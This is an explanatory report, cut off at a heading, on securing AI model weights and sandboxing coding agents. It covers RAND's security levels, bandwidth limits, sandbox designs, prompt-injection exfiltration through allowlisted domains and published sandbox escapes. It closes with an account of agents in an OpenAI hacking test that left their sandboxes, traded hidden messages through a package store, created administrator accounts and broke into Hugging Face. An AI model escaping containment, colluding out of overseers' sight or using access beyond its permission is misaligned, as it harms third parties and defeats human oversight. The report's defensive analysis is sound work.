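By the end of 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies that tied safeguards to a model's capabilities. Anthropic's version in force in May 2025 specified the capability thresholds at which protection had to increase and the safeguards then required. RAND found that such policies lacked concrete plans for security. Its researchers, led by Sella Nevo, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to work out what such plans might contain.

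They sorted attackers into five categories by the size of operation each could mount, and defined a security level (SL) for each category. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same organisation, uses the same five categories.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | Main additions for protecting weights |
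|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Encryption; restricted and logged access |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers; tracking of every copy; outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but good access | A few central copies; interfaces that make copying hard; approval by two people |
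| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Physically separate storage; output limits built into hardware |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network; formal verification of key hardware |

The researchers decided where each defence belonged by listing 38 kinds of attack and asking experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each would be for each attacker. A defence generally went into the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1. Eight kinds of attack seemed feasible only for states, so a company that planned only for criminals could reasonably ignore them.

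The scores are rounded expert opinion, and nobody has tested the levels by attacking laboratories built to each one. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about whether the highest levels made sense, because some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The levels are most useful for spotting what a laboratory has left out, because strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere.

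SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Layers count as independent if each should hold after all the others have failed completely, and testers have to attack each one separately. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating any one layer. With two layers the chance of getting through is 1%, and with four it is 0.01%. But if there is also a probability $c$ of finding a shared weakness, such as one administrator account that controls every layer, the chance with $n$ layers becomes

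$$c + (1-c)\,0.1^n$$

With $c = 1\%$, four layers leave a 1.01% chance and eight leave 1.00%. A laboratory in that position would gain much more from removing the shared account than from adding four layers.

### Using weights without being able to copy them

Researchers need to train, test and study models, so a laboratory can't block all access to the weights. Under SL3, they can work through a restricted interface, and RAND describes three ways to build one.

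A *reviewed interface* limits researchers to a few operations. For ordinary use, they send in text and receive tokens. For training, they can run data through the model and send back the corrections that training requires. Security staff have to review the operations carefully, because even a function that returns only one weight at a time could be called enough times to copy the whole model.

An *output-limited environment* is containment in the strict sense, because researchers can run any code they like next to the weights but only a small amount of data can leave.

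Researchers can work with the weights freely in an *isolated room*, on computers with no outside connection. Guards keep phones and storage devices out. The room suits the most open-ended research, but it is expensive and hard to provide for many people.

Under SL3, about 100 people would have access to the output-limited environment and 50 to the isolated room, and 20 could copy the weights. Some experts wanted only the low tens of people to have any access, which others considered unnecessary or impossible. Many popular debugging and interpretability tools need to read all the weights, so they fit none of the three designs unless they are rewritten or run in the isolated room.

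At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code in the software around the weights, even in an emergency. Copying the full weights requires several approvals, including one from a senior executive. SL4 adds a delay of perhaps 24 hours before a code change takes effect, so an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve one overnight.

Saltzer and Schroeder called this separation of privilege, and it depends on the approvals coming from separate people. If agents write and review code under employees' accounts, the laboratory has to make sure that one model can't supply both approvals.

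### What a bandwidth limit buys

The output limit works because weight files are large. Copying a file of size $S$ at a rate $r$ takes $S/r$, so for a 1 TB file

$$\frac{10^{12}\text{ bytes}}{10^{7}\text{ bytes/s}} = 10^5\text{ s} \approx 28\text{ hours}, \qquad \frac{10^{12}\text{ bytes}}{10^{5}\text{ bytes/s}} = 10^7\text{ s} \approx 116\text{ days.}$$

Suppose staff take two days to notice the copying. By then, a thief copying at 10 MB/s has the whole file, while one limited to 100 kB/s has 17 GB, or 1.7% of it. RAND thought it unclear whether about 1% of a model's weights would be useful to anybody. Even with the limit, staff still need to monitor for copying, because a thief who goes unnoticed for four months can get the whole file at 100 kB/s.

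A thief may not need the whole file. Models often store each weight in 16 bits but still work reasonably well with 4, which would reduce the 1 TB file to 250 GB. Part of a model may also be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore suggests calculating the limit as if the file were at least ten times smaller.

Its suggested limits are much stricter than 100 kB/s. At SL4, all connections out of a protected setup should together release no more than about 5% of the weights' size per year. For a 1 TB file, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 kB/s.

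| What leaves | At 10 MB/s | At 100 kB/s | At 1.6 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB weight file | 28 hours | 116 days | 20 years |
| 250 GB compressed copy | 7 hours | 29 days | 5 years |
| 10 MB code repository | 1 second | 100 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| 20 kB research note | Under a second | Under a second | 13 seconds |
| 256-bit encryption key | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |

The bottom rows show what a bandwidth limit can't protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues looked at *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Some are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. The experts they consulted worried most about people giving these insights away, often by accident. The main defence was to split up the information so that few employees knew all of it.

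A limit this strict also makes it harder to sell access to the model. At about four bytes per token, 1.6 kB/s allows 400 tokens a second. If each customer receives 50 tokens a second, one protected setup can serve eight customers at a time. The experts argued heatedly about rate limits, and some thought the limits would severely harm legitimate use. On these figures, that objection is strong for a commercial service but much weaker for weights in storage.

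Running many protected setups, each with its own copy and its own limit, weakens the protection. An attacker who controlled 1,000 of them could take a different part of the file from each and have the whole file in about a week. Personal quotas have the same weakness. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might get 1 GB of output a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. One stolen account would need almost 21 years to extract the 250 GB copy, but 50 stolen accounts would need only five months. The company also needs a limit on total output, enforced where none of the accounts can change it.

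Some thefts do not go through the limited connection. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, mentions that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, which SL2 already forbids. An attacker can also train an imitation of a model on the answers it gives to paying customers. To detect this imitation, the company has to look for unusual patterns in the questions, including patterns spread across many accounts.

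### Anthropic's controls and work towards SL5

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The company had not yet determined whether the model needed them, but it wanted to try them out before a model clearly did. The previous standard was meant to stop opportunistic thieves, while ASL-3 was aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

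Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights and an allowlist of the programs that could run on employees' computers. Most followed common practice at security-conscious organisations, but the limit on egress bandwidth was less common. Anthropic's systems monitored for unusual outgoing traffic from the places where it kept weights, and could block it if it looked like theft.

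Anthropic called these bandwidth controls preliminary. It hoped eventually to lower the limits until even a thief who had broken into much of the company would find it very difficult to remove the weights before somebody noticed. To set the limits, engineers also had to find out what data was leaving and why, which helped them detect and respond to other problems. Anthropic still planned to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders. Despite the matching number, ASL-3 is therefore not equivalent to RAND's SL3, which covers insiders.

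SL5 was out of reach in 2024. RAND believed that ordinary products and methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It expected laboratories to need new hardware and probably help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* later proposed a US national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities, to give the government and industry the option of SL5 protection if it became strategically important.

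*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns the goal into 43 controls, to be in place by 2028 or 2029. The standard is an *overlay*, which takes controls from a general catalogue, in this case NIST's Special Publication 800-53, and adapts them to one kind of system. The first edition concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because a laboratory has to plan those years ahead, while it can change software much later.

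### Advice and legal duties

None of these documents is law. RAND offered its levels as a guide for security teams, Anthropic wrote its own policy, and a laboratory can decide whether to aim for SL5. Meanwhile, governments and industry groups published broader documents that covered how AI systems are run as well as theft.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published in April 2024 by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations that run models built by somebody else. In August 2025, NIST proposed separate overlays for AI systems, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers, but left the detailed controls for later drafts. US federal agencies have to apply controls from NIST's catalogue to their own systems, but private laboratories usually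 don't have to. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a top ten for agents, which is also advisory.

Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce this requirement from August 2, 2026. It doesn't define "adequate", so companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and use it to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign must still meet the requirement in some other way.

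Signatories to the Code's safety and security chapter must set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is close to the range of SL3. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow what they publish, but it lets them decide how strong the protection should be.

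| Document | Boundaries | Monitoring | Containment | The model as a source of the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, April 2024 (advice) | Separate the AI system from the rest of the organisation's network | Log inputs and outputs; raise alerts on unauthorised access or changes | Hardened containers or virtual machines; weights in a restricted zone | Only as an imported file that may contain malicious code |
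| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 (voluntary way to meet a binding duty) | Record where weights are kept; restrict the people and software that can reach them | Watch for copying to unmanaged devices | Limits on output; sandboxes around models | Yes, as an insider that might copy out its own weights or commit sabotage |
| NIST overlays, proposed August 2025 (advice for private companies) | Access and network controls from the general catalogue | Audit controls from the catalogue | Isolation controls from the catalogue | Two of the five planned overlays cover agents |
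| OWASP agentic list, December 2025 (advice) | Narrow permissions for each agent; checks on messages between agents | Watch for behaviour outside the agent's task | Sandboxes for code that agents write | Yes, under the heading "rogue agents" |

### When the insider is a model

The five attacker categories from 2024 describe people and institutions, who might trick a model into running code, but they do not include the model itself as a potential thief. The EU Code of July 2025 does, and it requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. In 2026, SB 53 added a related duty for developers to explain how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may reveal secrets to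 an employee who has no permission to see them.

Some defences against human insiders don't work against a model. SL3 includes background checks, training in how to spot suspicious colleagues, and warnings that the company will prosecute. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, others had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. But a model has no criminal record to check, and the threat of prosecution can't deter it because it has no career to lose. The output limit, the reviewed interface and the isolated room don't depend on the insider's motives, so they work as well against a model as against an employee.

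Even these measures protect only the place where the weights are stored. An agent's commands run in a sandbox, which normally contains no weights, so a laboratory could meet every requirement for weight storage and still leave the sandbox with an open route to the internet. A bandwidth limit on that route would do little to prevent a break-in at another company. At 100 kB/s, an agent could send 50 web requests of 2 kB every second, or 4.3 million a day, and a break-in might need only a few. To stop one, the gateway has to check where each request is going and what it would do there.

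## Sandboxes for agent products, 2025 to 2026

A programmer's laptop holds source code, passwords and saved logins. A coding agent running on it can do whatever the programmer can do unless something limits it. The makers of these agents first tried to limit them by having them ask the programmer for approval before each risky step.

### Asking the user

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running most commands or using the network. Most of its users were programmers, who could look at a command and judge what it would do. Within weeks they were tiring of the prompts. In Anthropic's usage data, users approved about 93% of them, and the company believes that people paid less attention the more prompts they saw.

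Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so the 93% figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But a long run of harmless requests makes a harmful one easy to miss. Suppose one request in 2,000 is harmful and a programmer answers 100 prompts a day. A harmful request would appear about once every 20 working days, after almost 2,000 harmless ones, and few people would still be reading carefully by then.

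Experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They had moved from checking each step to watching for the agent going off course. Anthropic expects this monitoring to get harder as agents write more ambitious commands and work in groups.

A second model can answer some approval prompts for the user. Claude Code's action classifier lets some over-eager actions through, but it blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, so it hardly slows the work. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an optional reviewer that examines only the requests that would otherwise go to the user. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the action doesn't run if the reviewer fails or times out.

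In October 2025 Anthropic released a sandbox in which Claude Code can run commands without asking permission, because the operating system limits what the commands can do. Anthropic found that permission prompts fell by 84% in its internal use. This figure does not directly measure security. Having fewer prompts probably improves security too, though, because most of the remaining ones are requests to leave the sandbox, which deserve a careful look.

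### Anthropic's three designs

By May 2026 Anthropic had three agent products, each with a different sandbox. It chose each design partly based on how well the product's typical user could supervise the agent.

The chat service claude.ai runs the code it writes on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container that puts a second kernel between the program and the host. Since the code can't reach the user's computer, the sandbox mainly protects Anthropic's own systems and keeps tenants apart. The overhead is small, but the agent has no lasting workspace because the files disappear after the session. Before launch, Anthropic's reviewers focused on the parts the company had built itself, because gVisor had already withstood years of attacks.

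Claude Code has to run on the programmer's machine to use the programmer's files and tools. It relies on process sandboxes available on the operating system, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. A command goes through these steps:

1. A privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether the command has to run inside it.
2. The operating system starts the command with restrictions, which also apply to any program the command starts.
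3. The command can read files, but it can write only in the project folder.
4. To use the internet, the command has to go through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the domain and asks the user about unfamiliar ones.

This adds very little delay. The weak point is the process outside the sandbox, which can run a command without restrictions if an injected prompt triggers it or a tired programmer clicks to approve it. The programmer's credentials also stay on the same disk, where a command may be able to read them unless the programmer has blocked access to the folders that hold them.

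Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic doesn't expect to understand commands. It runs code in a full virtual machine on the user's computer, using the hypervisor that comes with macOS or Windows. The user chooses a folder, and the virtual machine can access only that folder and Claude's settings folder. Credentials stay in the computer's keychain. The virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions for one session, and revoking that token doesn't affect the user's own login.

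A folder can contain a link to somewhere else on the disk, so Cowork has to follow each link to its real target before checking whether the agent may use that target. The user can let the agent read a folder without changing it, or change files without deleting them. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel and would still work if an agent took full control of the virtual machine.

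Cowork's whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, so no outside process could grant it an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. Anthropic says this had minimal security impact, since the virtual machine still restricts the code. The move does weaken security somewhat, because the loop handles untrusted text and the virtual machine no longer protects the host from a flaw in it.

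The virtual machine also doesn't cover everything Cowork can do. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* points out that web search and page fetching bypass its network limits, and that Cowork browses in the user's own Chrome, logged in to their accounts. Many office workers keep more valuable data in those accounts than in any folder, so the browser may be the larger risk.

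### Codex and GitLab

By default, Codex on a programmer's machine can read almost any file, but it can write only in the project folder and cannot make network connections. Within that folder, Git's records and the agent's own settings are read-only.

OpenAI's hosted version of Codex works in two phases. During set-up, it can use the internet and the customer's secrets to install the libraries the project needs. The service then removes the secrets and, by default, cuts the internet connection before the agent starts. A hijacked agent would therefore be unable to steal those secrets or, under the default setting, send the source code over the internet.

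OpenAI had more trouble on Windows, which had no ready-made tool for the job. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why he and his colleagues at OpenAI rejected three built-in options:

- AppContainer, Windows's own application sandbox, suits programs with fixed needs, and a coding agent may call almost any tool.
- Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have separated Codex from the programmer's actual files and tools. Windows Home doesn't include it.
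- Marking the project folder as less trusted would have let every other low-trust program on the machine write there too.

The engineers' first prototype limited file changes properly but controlled the network only through settings that programs normally consult before connecting. A program could ignore the settings and connect anyway, and some harmless programs would have done so because they handled connections in their own way. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". It did not meet the requirements of Anderson's reference monitor, the 1972 design for checking every access, because programs could bypass the check.

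In the redesign, Codex runs commands under a separate Windows user account, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from that account. Windows now enforces the block regardless of a program's settings. Setup requires administrator permission, which the engineers had hoped to avoid.

GitLab, a company that hosts code and runs automated jobs on it, built its agent sandbox on Anthropic's open-source software. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* lists what a job can reach by default: local addresses, GitLab itself and the service that directs its agents. The job can write to the project folder and the general temporary folder, but it can't read the keys that give access to other machines.

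GitLab at first allowed writing to only one part of the temporary folder. Models kept trying to use the rest of it, as programmers do, and jobs fell back on clumsy workarounds. GitLab's *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* describes how it fixed this by allowing writes to the whole folder and moving the sandbox's settings to a place where the agent couldn't overwrite them.

| Product | What commands can reach | Where credentials sit | What enforces the limits | Main cost |
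|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Temporary files on Anthropic's servers | The user's computer is out of reach | gVisor and the surrounding server network | No lasting workspace |
| Claude Code | Most files for reading; the project folder for writing; approved sites | On the programmer's disk, where commands may be able to read them | The operating system, with a proxy outside the sandbox | The user has to judge exceptions |
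| Cowork | The chosen folder, Claude's settings and approved sites | In the computer's keychain, with a session token in the virtual machine | The hypervisor, with further controls in the guest | Starting a full virtual machine |
| Codex, local | Almost any file for reading; the project folder for writing; no network | On the programmer's machine, where commands can read most files | The operating system | Administrator set-up on Windows |
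| Codex, hosted | The project in an isolated container; no network | Available only during set-up | OpenAI's containers | New libraries need a change to the default |
| GitLab | The project and temporary folders; GitLab's own services | Only those the job needs | Anthropic's software on the machine that runs the job | Some jobs can't start the sandbox |

### Failures before and after consent

Anthropic reports that the standard components of its sandboxes held, including the hypervisors and gVisor, and that the failures came from software it had written itself.

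Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several flaws in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a project folder, but it read the project's settings at start-up, before asking. Those settings could make it run a program, so a programmer who opened a stranger's project could run the stranger's code without being asked. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code read the settings only after the user accepts. Saltzer and Schroeder had included start-up in their rule of complete mediation for the same reason.

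Asking for consent doesn't help if an attacker has fooled the user. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee willingly pasted in a prompt used to steal cloud credentials. Cowork's virtual machine would have kept Claude from accessing the credentials unless the user had selected the folder that held them.

The prompt stayed dangerous after the exercise. Staff shared it in Anthropic's internal chat to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. Anthropic added a distinctive string of text to the thread so that staff would notice if an agent read the prompt.

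### What an approved domain permits

Cowork needs access to Anthropic's servers, so their address was on its allowlist. PromptArmor, an AI security firm, showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network proxy let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist.

Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports PromptArmor's claim that the flaw first came to light in Claude Code in October 2025 and that Anthropic acknowledged it but did not fix it. Willison described the Cowork version in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* on January 14, 2026.

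An allowlist of domains controls where a request goes. It doesn't control what the request does there or whose account it uses. If $F(d)$ is the set of everything a client can do at domain $d$, an allowlist $A$ permits

$$\bigcup_{d \in A} F(d)$$

For a storage service, $F(d)$ includes uploading files to any account, even one created by an attacker. GitLab offers a list of about 170 domains that programmers commonly need, including code-hosting sites and general cloud storage. The list is off by default, and GitLab warns that those sites could be used to take data out.

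Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding another proxy, which passes requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because that is the only place where a request can be identified as coming from Cowork. At Anthropic's servers, a request with the attacker's key looks the same as one from any other customer. However, an agent that took full control of the virtual machine could probably get around the proxy.

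An approved service may also have more access than the sandbox. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that a workload that takes over a service gains access to everything the service can reach. A compromised package store with an open internet connection could therefore connect an otherwise isolated sandbox to the whole internet. GitLab recommends limiting the store to the few package sites it needs and blocking functions that sandboxes never use, such as its administration pages.

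### Isolation that hides the agent

Companies often install *endpoint security software* on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs and connections. This software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, because the isolation that contains the agent also blocks the software. It detects only one opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

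A process sandbox such as Codex's hides less from endpoint software, because its commands run as ordinary processes on the machine. The software can record that a command changed a file or tried to connect somewhere, but not why. OpenAI (2026) describes how its staff use Codex's logs to investigate the reason. When an alert arrives, an AI agent reads the user's original request, the tool calls, the approvals and any blocked connections. It then gives security staff an analysis to help them distinguish expected behaviour and honest mistakes from activity that needs a response.

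Codex exports no logs unless the customer turns logging on. Even then, it leaves out the text of prompts unless the customer asks for it, since prompts may contain source code and private data. A firm that keeps these defaults protects its employees' privacy better but will have less information for investigating an incident.

The best sandbox probably depends on the user. A virtual machine suits people who can't judge whether a command is safe, provided it exports its logs in real time. On a programmer's laptop, a company may reasonably accept a weaker boundary than a virtual machine so that it can see what the agent is doing.

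### When the sandbox doesn't start

GitLab's sandbox needs certain software and system permissions on the machine that runs the job. If either is missing, the job by default runs without the sandbox and prints a warning in its log. The network limits then no longer apply, so the agent can contact any address the machine can reach. GitLab says this default keeps customers' work going.

The default can matter more than the quality of the sandbox. Suppose the sandbox stops 99% of attempted thefts, but 5% of jobs run without it and nothing else protects them. The share of attempts that succeed is

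$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.0595$$

or about 6%, and unprotected jobs account for most of it. Improving the sandbox until it stopped 99.9% would lower the total only to 5.1%. Refusing to run the unprotected jobs would lower it to 1%.

Administrators can set GitLab to stop a job if the sandbox isn't available, which engineers call failing closed, but a fault in the sandbox then interrupts ordinary work. On June 3, 2026, such a fault prevented agents from starting if they had the default configuration and the sandbox switched on. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) traces the outage to a configuration change that didn't work with the sandbox's network proxy. The fallback for a missing sandbox didn't help, because the sandbox was present.

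Failing closed doesn't guarantee isolation either. GitLab checks that a command with the sandbox's name is available, but if a project supplies its own container image, that image determines what the command does. The project's set-up script also runs outside the sandbox, with the access tokens of whoever started the job. GitLab's *Security considerations* warns that anyone who can edit this script can affect what runs with a colleague's permissions.

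GitLab suggests a firewall around the machine that runs the jobs. The project can't replace the firewall, which still limits network access if the sandbox is missing.

### Files that other programs trust

An agent can stay within its sandbox and still cause code to run outside it. Programming tools read a project's files for build and test instructions, and some of those files name programs for the tools to run. If the agent writes such a file, a trusted tool outside the sandbox may later run the program named in it.

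Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, reported seven ways to escape the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Four relied on files that a program outside the sandbox later trusted. The others involved a sandbox that blocked only known dangers, a list of commands treated as safe by name regardless of their options, and a background service with more access than the agent.

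Vendors fixed five of the seven reported flaws. Google downgraded the two Antigravity reports because it thought the flaws were hard to exploit, since the user would first have to trust a malicious project or fall for another trick. That lowers the risk, but programmers often open other people's projects. Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells a product for monitoring this kind of handoff. The vendors' fixes show, however, that most of the flaws were real.

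Codex's read-only folders address part of the problem, but a rule based on folder names can miss the same settings kept under another name, as happened in Cursor. Cohen and colleagues recommend running the outside programs under the same limits as the agent where possible, and asking the user before the agent changes anything that could start a program. But programmers often want an agent to make such changes, so asking would bring back some of the prompts that the sandbox removed.

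The small firm in the running example has the same problem, even though its agent works in the provider's virtual machine. The provider deletes the machine after the session, but the agent's branch remains. Many firms test new branches automatically, so a changed build file could run on the firm's own servers before anybody reviews it. The firm can limit the damage by running those tests without passwords or internet access until somebody approves the branch.

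### Testing two layers together

In July 2026 Red Hat, which sells software for running containers, tested how two kinds of sandbox work together. It ran three copies of the same coding agent, all using the same model. One ran in a microVM, one in OpenShell, and one in OpenShell inside a microVM. OpenShell is an NVIDIA sandbox that limits which files, system calls and network destinations an agent can use, but it shares the host's kernel.

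Red Hat tried two attacks on each copy. In the data theft attack, a command tried to send the agent's environment settings, which can include passwords and keys, to a server that recorded whatever it received. Red Hat ran this command directly instead of using planted text to persuade the model to run it, so the result tests the network limit but doesn't show how often a model would obey such text.

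The kernel attack used a published Linux flaw that lets code in one container alter data shared with other containers on the same machine. After each attempt, Red Hat started a fresh container from the same image to see whether the change had spread. It cleared the shared memory between tests so that one couldn't affect the next.

| Protection | Data theft | Kernel attack |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVM only | Succeeded | Stopped |
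| OpenShell only | Stopped | Succeeded |
| OpenShell inside a microVM | Stopped | Stopped |

The microVM didn't stop the theft because virtual machines normally send data over the network. OpenShell's limits depend on the kernel working correctly, so it didn't stop the kernel attack.

The copy with both sandboxes stopped more kinds of attack, but by RAND's standard for independent layers, it still had only one layer against each. A mistake in OpenShell's list of destinations would have let the data out despite the microVM.

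Red Hat sells the microVM layer and had already argued for the combination before testing it. It also chose one attack to suit each sandbox. The six results are plausible because they follow from how the two designs work, but they don't give a failure rate. Red Hat published no figures for speed or memory overhead.

Whether a product needs both layers depends on what the agent is used for. akingscote thinks an off-the-shelf sandbox may be enough for a coding agent on a programmer's machine, but that tests of a model's hacking ability need several nested layers with monitoring throughout. In those tests, developers ask the model to look for flaws, and the sandbox may have some too.

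## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion, May to July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when agents got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit the flaw to obtain a secret string called a *flag*. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. The environment therefore had to contain whatever the agents tried.

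Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both of which study AI risk. OpenAI describes the research model as similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained for persistence and for working with other agents.

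### The environment as designed

Each run had its own container, where the agent could run commands and install software. OpenAI set the network limits separately from the container and gave these runs no direct internet access.

Most software depends on packages from public registries. OpenAI supplied them through a shared package store, JFrog's Artifactory, which it ran on its own machines. When an agent requested a package, the store downloaded it from the internet if it didn't already have a copy. Many workloads logged in to the store with the same credential. Some research workloads could also read web pages through a separate web cache with centrally enforced rules.

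This looked safe assuming agents could use the store only to get packages, because they would then never contact an outside site themselves or be able to affect each other through the store. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness as it understood the threat at the time. But every run could reach the store, and the store could reach the internet, so a single flaw in the store could break both the isolation between runs and their isolation from the internet.

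### Missed warnings, May 8 to July 7

On May 8, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, which it couldn't reach because it had no internet access. It tried to make the package store fetch the files and failed, but the attempt left a file in the store. Four days later, an agent that was missing a protein database file wrote a note in the store asking other agents to upload the file. By May 13, other agents had found such notes and begun adding their own. They didn't need to exploit a security flaw to use the store as a message board, because the shared credential already let them write to it.

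On May 26, agents first reached the internet through a flaw in the store. An OpenAI team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access at about the same time, but both continued into June. On June 11, OpenAI began training the persistent research model, which could read what earlier agents had left in the store. The June 11 date comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarizes a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

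Agents gained administrator access to the store on June 26. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a scan of its internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. They had identified the cause correctly, so better detection would probably not have changed their decision. They seem to have had no rule for stopping a run after such a finding.

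Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and caused an outage. Responders investigated the next day and found an administrator account that the agents had created. The responders took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt copy online on July 6. They also removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the functions they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog.

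Responders had seen the message board on June 27, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't appreciate that agents had been communicating with each other. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

### From the package store to Hugging Face

The first agent transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed begin at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. By 00:06 on July 8, an agent had reached a public website through the rebuilt store. The repair had stopped three earlier attempts, but agents found another route about three hours into the new runs.

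| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet through the package store and set up a new message board in it |
| July 9 | Agents took over an outside container belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base |
| July 10 | An agent found Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board |
| July 11 | Hugging Face's data-processing machines disclosed production credentials, then ran the agents' commands |
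| July 12 | Agents gained administrator access in several Hugging Face clusters and copied private data |
| July 13 | Agents copied private source code, and Hugging Face shut out those still active |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| July 19 | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | The two companies realised that they were investigating the same incident |

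The agents got into Hugging Face through a service that processes datasets users upload. As with the hostile model files described earlier, the platform treated a customer's upload as data when it could run code. The agents then took credentials from the cloud's metadata service, among other places. In 2024, Wiz had used the same kind of credential to get out of Hugging Face's model-testing service. Hugging Face fixed that case, but the dataset service evidently still gave such credentials to code that shouldn't have had them.

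Once the agents could run commands on one machine, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator access across several clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face counted 3,779 actions by the agents on July 9, 1,135 on July 10, 7,677 on July 11 (a Saturday), 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. Hugging Face said on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so the agents probably had most of the weekend before anybody responded.

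OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity by the package store's accounts. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from an internal store and used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to escape a container. They also took control of one of OpenAI's own clusters. OpenAI says this affected no customer data.

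OpenAI's responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left at another outside service. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two because its intruder had used them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package store. The exchange connected OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face intrusion a week after the attack had ended, and OpenAI made the connection public on July 21.

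### What set the agents off

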